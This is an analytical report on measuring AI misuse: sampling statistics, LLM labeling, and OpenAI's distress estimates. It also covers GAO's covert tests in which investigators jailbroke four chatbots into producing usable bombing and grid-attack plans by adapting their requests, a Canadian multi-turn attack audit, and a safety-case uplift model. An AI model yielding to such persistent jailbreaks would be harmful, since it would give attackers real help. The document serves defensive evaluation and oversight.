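| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

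About one in 500 views on Facebook was of violent or graphic content that broke Meta's rules. Meta attributes the rise in this content to real-world events, and the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. When YouTube first published the rate in April 2021, it was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. YouTube's single figure covers all its rules except those on spam, while Meta reports each type of content separately, so readers can't tell from the figures which company's service has less abuse.

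A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so an AI company would sample conversations or users instead of views.

### The margin of error

If a share p of a random sample of n conversations breaks the rules, the estimate and its 95% margin are

p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n).

If reviewers read a random sample of 100,000 conversations and find 200 violations, the estimated violation rate is 0.2%, plus or minus 0.028 percentage points. If the company drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

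Measuring rare harms takes far larger samples. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a certain crime, a sample of 10,000 contains one case on average, but it has a 37% chance of containing none. For rare harms, the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases found.

| Conversations read | Cases expected at 1 in 10,000 | Margin as a share of the estimate |
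|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | ±196% |
| 100,000 | 10 | ±62% |
| 1 million | 100 | ±20% |
| 4 million | 400 | ±10% |

In the first row, the range extends below zero, so the formula can't be used. Even a margin of 20% would require reading a million conversations. At five minutes each, that would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 people working full time for a year.

### Oversampling risky conversations

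A company can get a better estimate from the same amount of reading by reading a larger share of the conversations that are more likely to involve abuse. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which involve fraud. Software gives every conversation a risk score, and the 100,000 with the highest scores include 800 of the fraud cases. Reviewers read one in ten of these high-scoring conversations and one in 100 of the rest.

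| Group | Conversations | Read | Frauds found | Frauds each one represents | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Fraud is more than seven times as common in this sample as on the service, but the weights in the fifth column correct for that. The margin of error is about 33%, compared with 59% for an ordinary random sample of the same size.

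Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two frauds that reviewers found among the 99,000 conversations they read in the second group. One more would raise the estimate by 100. If the company skipped this group to save time, it would miss the frauds its software doesn't recognize, which are the ones it knows least about.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this approach every day for more than a year, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest multiplies an item's views by its risk score to set the item's chance of selection, then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. When the researchers simulated a risk score that had become much less reliable, the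 range of uncertainty widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. An AI company could therefore use its existing abuse detectors to choose what to sample, even if they aren't very good.

### Labeling with language models

Pinterest also has a language model label the sample. People check a random subset of its labels, and the model must perform about as well as a panel of three human reviewers before Pinterest uses it for a new policy. Using the model cut the cost by more than 90%.

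For rare harms, the main danger is that the model labels innocent content as a violation. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of all other conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a violation, the estimated prevalence will be 0.19%, almost double the true rate. If one in 10,000 is a violation, the estimate will be 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate.

A standard correction is

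true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate),

where recall means the model's own. In the second case, that gives (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is right. But if the company thought the false positive rate was 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be negative.

For rare harms, having people check every conversation the model labels as a violation is safer. In a sample of a million conversations with 100 violations, the model would label about 1,090 conversations. Reviewers could read them all in a few weeks and would find the 90 real violations. The company would then divide 90 by 0.9 to account for the ten the model missed. The 0.9 would have to come from testing the model on known violations, so the estimate could still be too low if people had invented new kinds of abuse.

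### Estimating recall

The same kind of sample can show how much a monitoring program misses. Suppose a program catches 1,000 violations in 10 million conversations. Reviewers then read 100,000 random conversations that the program didn't flag, and find three more violations. There are about 9,999,000 unflagged conversations, so the program probably missed about

3 ÷ 100,000 × 9,999,000 ≈ 300 violations.

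Its recall is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 300), or 77%.

With only three cases, the usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work, so the company should use one designed for small counts. Finding three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 violations per 100,000 conversations. The program could therefore have missed between about 62 and 877 violations, and its recall could be from 53% to 94%. If reviewers read a million unflagged conversations and found 30 violations, the range for recall would narrow to 70% to 83%.

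A random sample of 100,000 conversations can contain no violations even if the monitoring program missed some. If it had missed 300 in a total of 10 million conversations, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in 20.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few labels. If one of the three violations is actually a novelist's research, the estimated recall rises from 77% to 83%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the sensible precaution of having two people review a sample and a third decide when they disagree. Meta uses this method to check random samples of the content it has removed, and Anthropic could check a random sample of its bans in much the same way. In the first half of 2026, Meta found that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct. If only 92% of the 1,000 violations in the example were real, recall would be 920 ÷ 1,220,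 or 75%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* describes a simple filter that removed comments containing certain words from a collection of 1.7 million comments on news sites. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, but its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was only 33%. Toxic comments were common enough among those it left up, at 4.1%, that reviewers would need to label only about 2,200 comments in an ordinary random sample to place recall between 29% and 38%. Grouping the comments by risk score before sampling could reduce that labeling by up to half.

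### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published prevalence estimates for a different kind of problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious mental health problems or unusual attachment to the chatbot. The last column converts its percentages to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman announced earlier that month.

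| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. The message figure for suicide is defined more broadly than the user figure because it also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

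OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of distress, reviewed its definitions with outside experts and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It did not publish the size of its sample, a margin of error or the error rates of its detection system. It warned that its estimates might "change materially" and that later estimates might not be comparable with earlier ones. It also said that it accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases.

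Those missing error rates could greatly change the estimate, because very different true shares can produce the same reported 0.15%. If the system flagged 80% of users with suicidal plans and 0.1% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If it flagged half of users with suicidal plans and 0.01% of everyone else, the true share would be 0.28%, or 2.2 million people.

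The 560,000 users weren't necessarily seeking mental health help, although Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described them that way. Someone who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may want help with the aircraft rather than with his mental health. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. To find out, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same users over time.

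Even with these problems, the estimates are more informative than a ban count because they describe the users rather than OpenAI's response to them. A suicidal person usually hasn't done anything that would justify a ban. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. During that time, the ban count could have been the same whether a thousand or a million users were in distress.

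OpenAI also estimated that an update to its model had reduced undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real conversations. This is closer to an outcome, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many undesired responses remain. The same reduction would leave a rate of about 10% if it had started at 30%, or about 1% if it had started at 3%. OpenAI did publish compliance scores on difficult test conversations, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. Judging the responses is also hard, since clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

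In October 2026, OpenAI released new figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without a break. These figures don't measure distress, so they can't show whether the 2025 estimates have gone up or down.

The same month, outside testers found a possible gap in OpenAI's response to distress. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. If alerts worked a quarter of the time, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be 3%. But all the accounts were new, and alerts might work better on accounts with a longer history.

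### How a prevalence figure can mislead

A company defines what counts as a violation, so it can change the measured prevalence of violations without changing what people see. In 2021, the NZ Herald pointed out that YouTube's violation rate could fall if YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations. The rate can also rise when a company becomes stricter. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in 2025 to tougher rules on online gambling.

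Better reviewers can have the same effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows measured nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. It gave largely the same explanation for several increases the quarter before, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

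In March 2026, Meta also announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell between late 2025 and mid-2026, a period that includes this change. Meta credits better enforcement and may be right, but the new labeling method could account for part of the fall. Meta could settle this by labeling the same sample with both methods and publishing both results. Any company that changes its rules or its reviewers should do the same.

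A company's definition of abuse can also stop matching what the public cares about. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech on its platforms. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. Meta reported that prevalence stayed steady across most problem areas. Both could be correct, because the group counted comments while Meta estimates views, and because a comment the group considers hateful may not break Meta's current rules.

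A falling rate can also hide growing severity. Suppose an AI company finds 1,000 violations per million conversations one year, made up of 998 cases of spam and two of serious help with a weapon. The next year it finds 490 cases of spam and ten of serious help with a weapon. The service has become more dangerous even though prevalence has halved. Companies should therefore publish separate rates for the most serious harms, even though those rates will have the widest margins of error.

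The number of times people see abusive content doesn't measure how much harm it causes. Of the people who see a scam advertisement, a thousand may lose nothing and one may lose their savings. For a chatbot, a request for help with a crime may count as a violation even if the model refuses it, so reviewers should record whether the model helped and whether its answer was useful enough to matter.

### Outside checks of Meta's figures

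At least two outside groups have examined how Meta produces its numbers. The first was an expert advisory group that Facebook asked to judge whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the company gave the group confidential details about how it sampled, labeled and measured violations, and used the group's early findings to improve its definitions. A review like this can find a badly designed method, but a good method can still produce bad numbers if content reviewers apply the rules carelessly.

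The second check was an assessment by the accounting firm EY. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's opinion that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under specified criteria. The report also lists the controls EY assessed, including those on how Meta collected, moved between systems, combined and reported data on prevalence and enforcement.

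This is good evidence that Meta wasn't inventing its figures or making large arithmetic mistakes. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its criteria without judging whether those criteria capture the harm people care about. The opinion also covers only one quarter, years before Meta changed its reviewer training and introduced AI into its measurements, so it offers little assurance about the 2026 figures. YouTube's rate hadn't been independently audited when the company first published it, though YouTube didn't rule out an audit.

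The most useful additional check would be to have outsiders label part of the company's sample without seeing the company's labels. For example, clinicians could review 1,000 users whom OpenAI's system had flagged for suicidal planning. If they agreed with only 600 of those flags, the estimate of 1.2 million people a week would fall to 720,000, not counting users the system had missed. To find those users, the clinicians would also need to review some who weren't flagged.

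### The privacy cost

Nearly everyone whose conversation is in a random sample has done nothing wrong. In the recall example, reviewers read 99,997 innocent conversations to find three violations. Some of those people will have written about an illness, an affair or a child in trouble. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a woman called Sarah says she felt as though her job was to read people's diaries.

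If a language model read the sample first, this intrusion would be much smaller. In the earlier example, people would read about 1,090 conversations instead of a million. Users might still object to a machine reading their messages, but AI companies' classifiers already do, and OpenAI has used AI judges to look for bad model behavior across millions of conversations. When OpenAI published examples, it paraphrased the judges' findings, which can also protect users.

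Removing names only partly protects users' privacy, because a woman who describes her divorce, her small town and her job as its only vet is easy to identify without her name. Companies should also limit who can open the sample, delete it after a fixed time and publish only totals. Oversampling also protects privacy, because reviewers need to read fewer conversations for the same margin of error.

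Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and takes no action against the people whose content it samples. An AI company should follow the same rule for ordinary violations, so that being sampled doesn't make a user more likely to lose their account. The company should make a narrow exception for emergencies, such as when a reviewer finds someone about to kill themselves or another person, and tell users about it in advance.

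Letting users opt out of the sample would protect those who care most about privacy, but fraudsters have more reason than most people to opt out, so the company would probably underestimate fraud. A better compromise may be to sample less often. Pinterest needs daily figures to spot new problems quickly, but two careful samples a year would be enough to accompany Anthropic's half-yearly ban counts.

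## Covert tests of chatbots by US government auditors

In a covert test, auditors pose as offenders and see whether a monitoring program stops them. Because they know how many attempts they made, they also know how many the program missed. Covert tests are useful for offenses such as planning a bombing, which are so rare that random sampling seldom turns them up.

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, but all four still produced attack plans that GAO judged usable, each in less than 12 hours.

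### How GAO ran the tests

GAO picked the four most-used platforms. With the help of experts, it also picked two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the four platforms A to D in the published results, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

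According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop each test when the platform gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. They first tried prewritten prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they adapted their requests to each chatbot's answers, using techniques that GAO called common.

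If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that all four platforms passed. A good score on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to someone who keeps trying.

GAO then checked the plans by visiting places the chatbots had suggested and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. It did not build or attack anything, and did not check every step. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Some details were wrong, such as the location of roads on one chatbot's map, but an attacker who visited the site could notice such mistakes as easily as the investigators did.

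### Safeguards that activated without preventing the result

The platforms reacted to GAO's requests by refusing them, removing information or suspending accounts. A company could count each reaction as evidence that its safeguards work. One company suspended GAO's account, which would count as a correct ban, but Brinsa writes that it did so only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chats the day after testing, when the investigators already had their plans, and GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

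OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a compliance rate of 99.1%. But someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If each response had an independent 3-in-325 chance of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one bad response in 325 would be

1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 95%.

The responses weren't independent, because the investigators learned from each answer. Responses that followed the policy may also have supplied parts of the plan. A company that wants to know how well it stops determined people should therefore measure the share of whole attempts that succeed, as well as the share of responses that break its rules.

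### The companies' comments and GAO's answer

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, writing to GAO, did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

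ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. OpenAI could count ChatGPT's responses, so it evidently had some of the conversations. Future auditors should give every company the names of the test accounts after testing, so it can check the results against its own records and find out why its safeguards failed.

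GAO accepted that the companies would keep refining their safeguards but concluded that the technology can be dangerous in its current state. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were concerned about misuse and were researching it. He did not think this changed the result, because the investigators had got the information they wanted. GAO made no recommendations.

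The chatbots' help would matter less if an attacker could easily have found the same information elsewhere. GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" but said the platforms had turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Auditors could measure this difference by asking a second group of investigators to produce the same plans with only a search engine. The time saved probably matters more for impulsive or unskilled attackers, who might give up during weeks of research, than for patient and competent ones.

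The companies might also have caught the accounts later. An attacker with a plan still needs to buy supplies and travel, so a company that noticed the conversation the next day could warn the police in time. A ban alone might not be enough, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed. GAO intended to stop testing once it had an attack plan, so its tests can't show how many accounts the companies would have caught over the following month. Its main results table also combines refusals, removals and suspensions in one row and has no row for police referrals.

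Newer models may well do better. GAO began testing in April and released its results in November, and by then all four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards. However, GAO's report cites a June statement by Anthropic that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's restrictions). Newer models are also better at planning, so a failure could now do more harm. GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the improvements worked.

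### What four tests can show

GAO got past the safeguards on each platform, which proves that they can fail. It is much harder to say how often they fail, as Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

GAO's one success on each platform is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with any failure rate from 5% to 100%, because safeguards that fail in one of every 20 such tests have a 5% chance of failing in a single test. The range narrows if the four tests are treated as independent attempts with the same failure rate. The chance of four successes in a row is that rate raised to the fourth power, which is 5% when the rate is about 47%, so the shared rate would probably be at least that high.

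The 47% applies only to attempts like GAO's, in which investigators were willing to spend up to 24 working hours on each platform. Many would-be criminals will give up after the first refusal, and a few will keep trying for months. The tests also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO tried only one scenario on each platform and one scenario may have been harder than the other.

### When every test fails to get through

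Suppose testers make n independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If the true chance of getting through is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

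| Attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A company that stopped all 100 test attacks could still let through 3% of attempts. Someone who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the attacks the company cares about. A hundred slightly different versions of one request count as far fewer than 100 independent tests. If the company trained its detector on those same requests, a perfect record would be very weak evidence that the detector catches new ones.

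### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The DHS inspector general has long sent undercover investigators through airport checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. The detailed results are secret, but according to figures leaked to the press in 2015, the checkpoints failed to stop investigators in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. Allowing for chance, the true failure rate for tests like these was probably at least 88%.

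The homeland security secretary reassigned the acting head of TSA and ordered the agency to retrain officers and retest its equipment. According to press reports, officers failed around 80% of another round of tests in 2017. If both figures are right, officers went from catching about 4% of test items to about 20%. But outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from better screening without knowing whether the investigators used the same items and hid them equally well.

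TSA also had trouble knowing whether its machines kept working after it installed them. DHS OIG's audit *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020) examined the body scanners that look for non-metallic weapons and explosives. TSA had bought 962 of them for about $126 million. Before deploying the scanners, TSA certified that they met a required detection rate, but it never measured the rate again at the checkpoints.

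Officers calibrated the scanners before each shift by placing a test object inside. This confirmed that a scanner was on and could display an object, but did not measure how often it would find a hidden explosive. TSA's covert tests only sometimes included the scanners, and the team that ran the tests had not reviewed the detection standards in more than five years. Local airports also tested whether officers responded correctly to an alarm. DHS OIG concluded that covert tests could not replace continual monitoring of the detection rate.

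TSA officials said it wasn't feasible to test scanners at airports with live explosives, and the auditors suggested harmless imitations made in a laboratory. TSA agreed to write a plan for monitoring the detection rate and expected to finish it by the end of 2021. It also agreed to set national targets for how many passengers the scanners should screen.

AI companies risk making the same mistake if they rely on tests done before a model's release. An old scanner may wear out, but a misuse detector can get worse even if its software never changes, because users learn what it misses. Companies should keep measuring how often the detector catches realistic attempts at misuse, since checking that it is running would not reveal this decline.

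### A Canadian comparison of apps and models

Covert tests can also help measure what a company's added safeguards contribute beyond the model's own refusals. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They ran 420 attacks in English and French, each lasting several turns, covering six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot produced the harmful content in full, which happened in 145 cases (35%).

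For three of the companies, the researchers compared the consumer app with the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Companies usually add fewer safeguards to the API, so the researchers used it to approximate the model without added safeguards. The difference in success rates is an estimate of the effect of the app's additional safeguards.

| Company | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
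|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% | 38% |
| Google | 62% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta | No public API | 5% |

The 7% figure for Anthropic is calculated from the other figures. If the researchers ran 60 attacks on each of the seven products, the published rates account for 141 of the 145 successes, so four of the 60 attacks on Claude's app succeeded.

ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the two used different models. The API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues rightly say they can't tell whether the app's added safeguards or the different models caused the gap.

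The auditors concluded that Gemini's app adds essentially no protection, which is slightly too strong. With 60 attacks on each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points. Even if the app's safeguards lowered the attack success rate by 12 percentage points, the tests could still have produced these results by chance.

Claude's API stopped almost every attack, so the app could not have done much better. None of the 30 or so English attacks through the API succeeded, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The difference between Claude's API and app is only three attacks and could easily be due to chance.

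Meta's app blocked most attacks with a classifier before the model could answer, so the researchers couldn't test whether the model would have refused them. They also described the classifier as blunt. They measured only harmful answers because companies already lose customers when their chatbots refuse too much. This choice is reasonable, but a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on their test.

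Steel and colleagues also found that a newer Gemini release was no more resistant than the older one. Google may have improved it in other ways, but this result is a reason not to assume that newer models have fixed the problems GAO found.

A company could run a cleaner version of this comparison itself by giving testers the same model with its added safeguards switched on and off. Even then, it would learn only what the safeguards do during a conversation. The Canadian audit wasn't designed to measure whether the companies later closed accounts or told the police.

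### A program of repeated tests

A regulator could build on GAO's work by repeating the same tests every six months. It might choose 25 scenarios, such as a romance scam, a break-in to a company's network and an attack on a former workplace, and have four testers try each one, for a total of 100 tests per platform. Every test would use the same kind of account and the same time limit, and judges who don't know which platform produced an answer would decide whether it was usable.

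The scenarios should stay fixed, but testers should be free to choose their words, since none of GAO's prewritten prompts exposed a failure. The regulator should keep the scenarios secret and replace a few in each round, in case companies learn to recognize them. It should measure changes over time using only the scenarios that appear in both rounds. Each scenario should also have a harmless counterpart, such as a novelist asking about a similar crime, to show how often the safeguards block innocent people.

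The people who run the monitoring program shouldn't know when a test is happening, because they might watch new accounts more closely. One or two people elsewhere in the company could hold a sealed list of test accounts and check it before any referral is sent. If a referral concerned a test account, they would record it and stop it, so that auditors could see what the company decided without armed police going to a tester's home.

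Testing should continue after the chatbot has given usable help. The tester could keep using the account for 30 days while the regulator records when the software first flags the account, when a person reviews it and when the company suspends it or decides to call the police. The table shows invented results for two rounds of 100 tests.

| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No usable help | 60 | 60 |
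| Usable help, caught within a day | 5 | 25 |
| Usable help, caught in 2 to 30 days | 10 | 10 |
| Usable help, not caught in 30 days | 25 | 5 |

Testers got usable help in 40% of tests both times, so the model is no better at refusing, and an audit that recorded only whether testers got help would find no change. But the share who got help and went undetected for a month fell from 25% to 5%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The monitoring program has become much better at finding the people the model helped.

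The value of that improvement depends on the crime. Catching a romance scammer within a day could save most of the victims, because the scam takes weeks, but catching someone a day after they get working code for a break-in may be too late. The regulator should set a deadline for each scenario, based on how soon a real offender could use the help, and count later detections as misses. To estimate the harm prevented, it would also need to know how many real offenders make such attempts and what they would do without the chatbot.

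## Modeling how much harm safeguards prevent

GAO's investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, but their tests couldn't show how many more attacks such plans would lead to. A company could wait to see how much fraud occurs, but it can't do the same with attacks because a single one might kill thousands of people.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose estimating the harm in advance. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They wrote it for a hypothetical company and did not estimate the risk of any real product.

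### The argument

The company sets a limit, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year, and then claims that its assistant adds less than that to the expected harm. To support the claim, it has to show that it knows how the assistant could help cause the harm, that its tests don't underestimate the risk, that it would fix a growing problem in time, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

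The company divides each of these into smaller claims and gives evidence for them. For example, it claims that the people testing its safeguards are better at evading them than real attackers are. As evidence, it can show that it hired the testers for their skill, pays them for getting past the safeguards, and gives them no shares in the company. A critic who doubts one of the smaller claims can see which conclusions depend on it.

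The example covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Covering a hostile government or a well-funded gang would require a separate safety case.

### The uplift model

Anthropic describes uplift in individual hacking cases. Clymer and colleagues instead calculate it as a yearly total, starting from

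risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average chance of success depends on how long people persist and how much they can achieve in that time. In symbols,

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how many attackers invest a time t, and p(t) is their chance of success if they do.

The company calculates this risk three times, changing only p(t). For a world without the assistant, experts estimate p(t) from how long the attack takes to prepare. For an assistant with no safeguards, they raise p(t) based on tests of what the model can do. For the assistant with safeguards, they work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

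p_safeguards(w + E) = p_no safeguards(w).

Here w is the time an attacker spends on useful work, and E is the extra time they spend evading safeguards to get the answers they need for it. If one month of work requires two months of evasion, the attacker needs three months to make the progress they could have made in one with an unprotected assistant.

The company measures E by giving testers a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. It records how many requests each tester gets answered over time and compares the answers with those of the unprotected model.

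The added risk, or uplift, is the risk with safeguards minus the risk without the assistant. (The published formula for the risk without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one. This is probably a misprint, since it would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards worked at all.)

Many safety tests leave out the first of the three calculations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that reports on people's attempts to break a model's safeguards rarely estimate what those people could have done with an ordinary web search.

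### An invented example

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage, and the company has set a limit of $50 million a year in added risk. Seventy of them give up after a month, 25 after three months and five after nine months. The safeguards add two days for every day of useful work, so attackers progress at a third of the normal speed. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of useful work.

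| Time invested | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance with assistant, no safeguards | Chance with assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 5 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.0125 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| **Expected damage per year** | | $12.5 million | $270 million | $45 million |

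The last column follows from the one before it. With safeguards, nine months of effort achieves what three months would without them, so the chance of success falls from 2% to 0.4%.

The assistant adds $32.5 million a year ($45 million − $12.5 million), which is under the limit. Without safeguards, it would have added $257.5 million, so the safeguards remove about 87% of the added risk.

The number of attempts is probably the least certain input. Most people who try and fail are never noticed, so the experts' estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

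| Attempts per year | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk with safeguards | Under the $50 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25.75 million | $3.25 million | Yes |
| 100 | $257.5 million | $32.5 million | Yes |
| 1,000 | $2.575 billion | $325 million | No |

The company would be under its limit even without safeguards if there were 10 attempts a year, and far over it even with safeguards if there were 1,000. But the safeguards remove 87% of the added risk in every row, because the number of attempts multiplies all the risks equally. The model is therefore much more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that a product is safe enough to release.

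An error in the measured delay has a less regular effect. If the safeguards added 20 days of delay per day of work instead of two, nobody in the example would get two weeks of useful work done. The formula would then give an added risk of −$12.5 million, as if the assistant protected the public by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste months on it, but others would switch to working without it, so a cautious company should count the added risk as zero.

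### What bans and repairs contribute

In the model, bans add to the delay. Constantly banning the testers would leave them little time to look for weaknesses, so the company lets them keep their accounts. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use, such as buying stolen identities.

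Suppose the company in the example bans an attacker after every ten days of useful work, and the attacker needs five days to open another account. Bans then cause half a day of the two-day delay. Without them, the expected damage would rise from $45 million to about $60 million, assuming the chance of success changes linearly between the rows of the table. Bans therefore prevent roughly $15 million of damage a year. If attackers could buy a verified account in an hour, bans would prevent almost nothing, no matter how many accounts the company closed.

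This is a better way to value bans than counting them, and a company could fairly cheaply measure how long it takes to replace a banned account. But although the hypothetical company reports the worst cases to the authorities, the model leaves out arrests. In the model, the assistant and its safeguards affect risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This omission makes the estimated risk too high, which is safer than making it too low, but it also means the model can't be used to judge whether reporting is worthwhile.

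Fixing jailbreaks quickly also adds to the delay. The company looks for new jailbreaks every day, partly by paying people who report them, and retrains its models and filters to resist them. An attacker who finds one may get only a few useful answers before it stops working, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of the plan. A tester with nothing else to do could get every request answered that afternoon. To make the test more realistic, the company blocks the tester's jailbreak after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first, and the tester has to find another.

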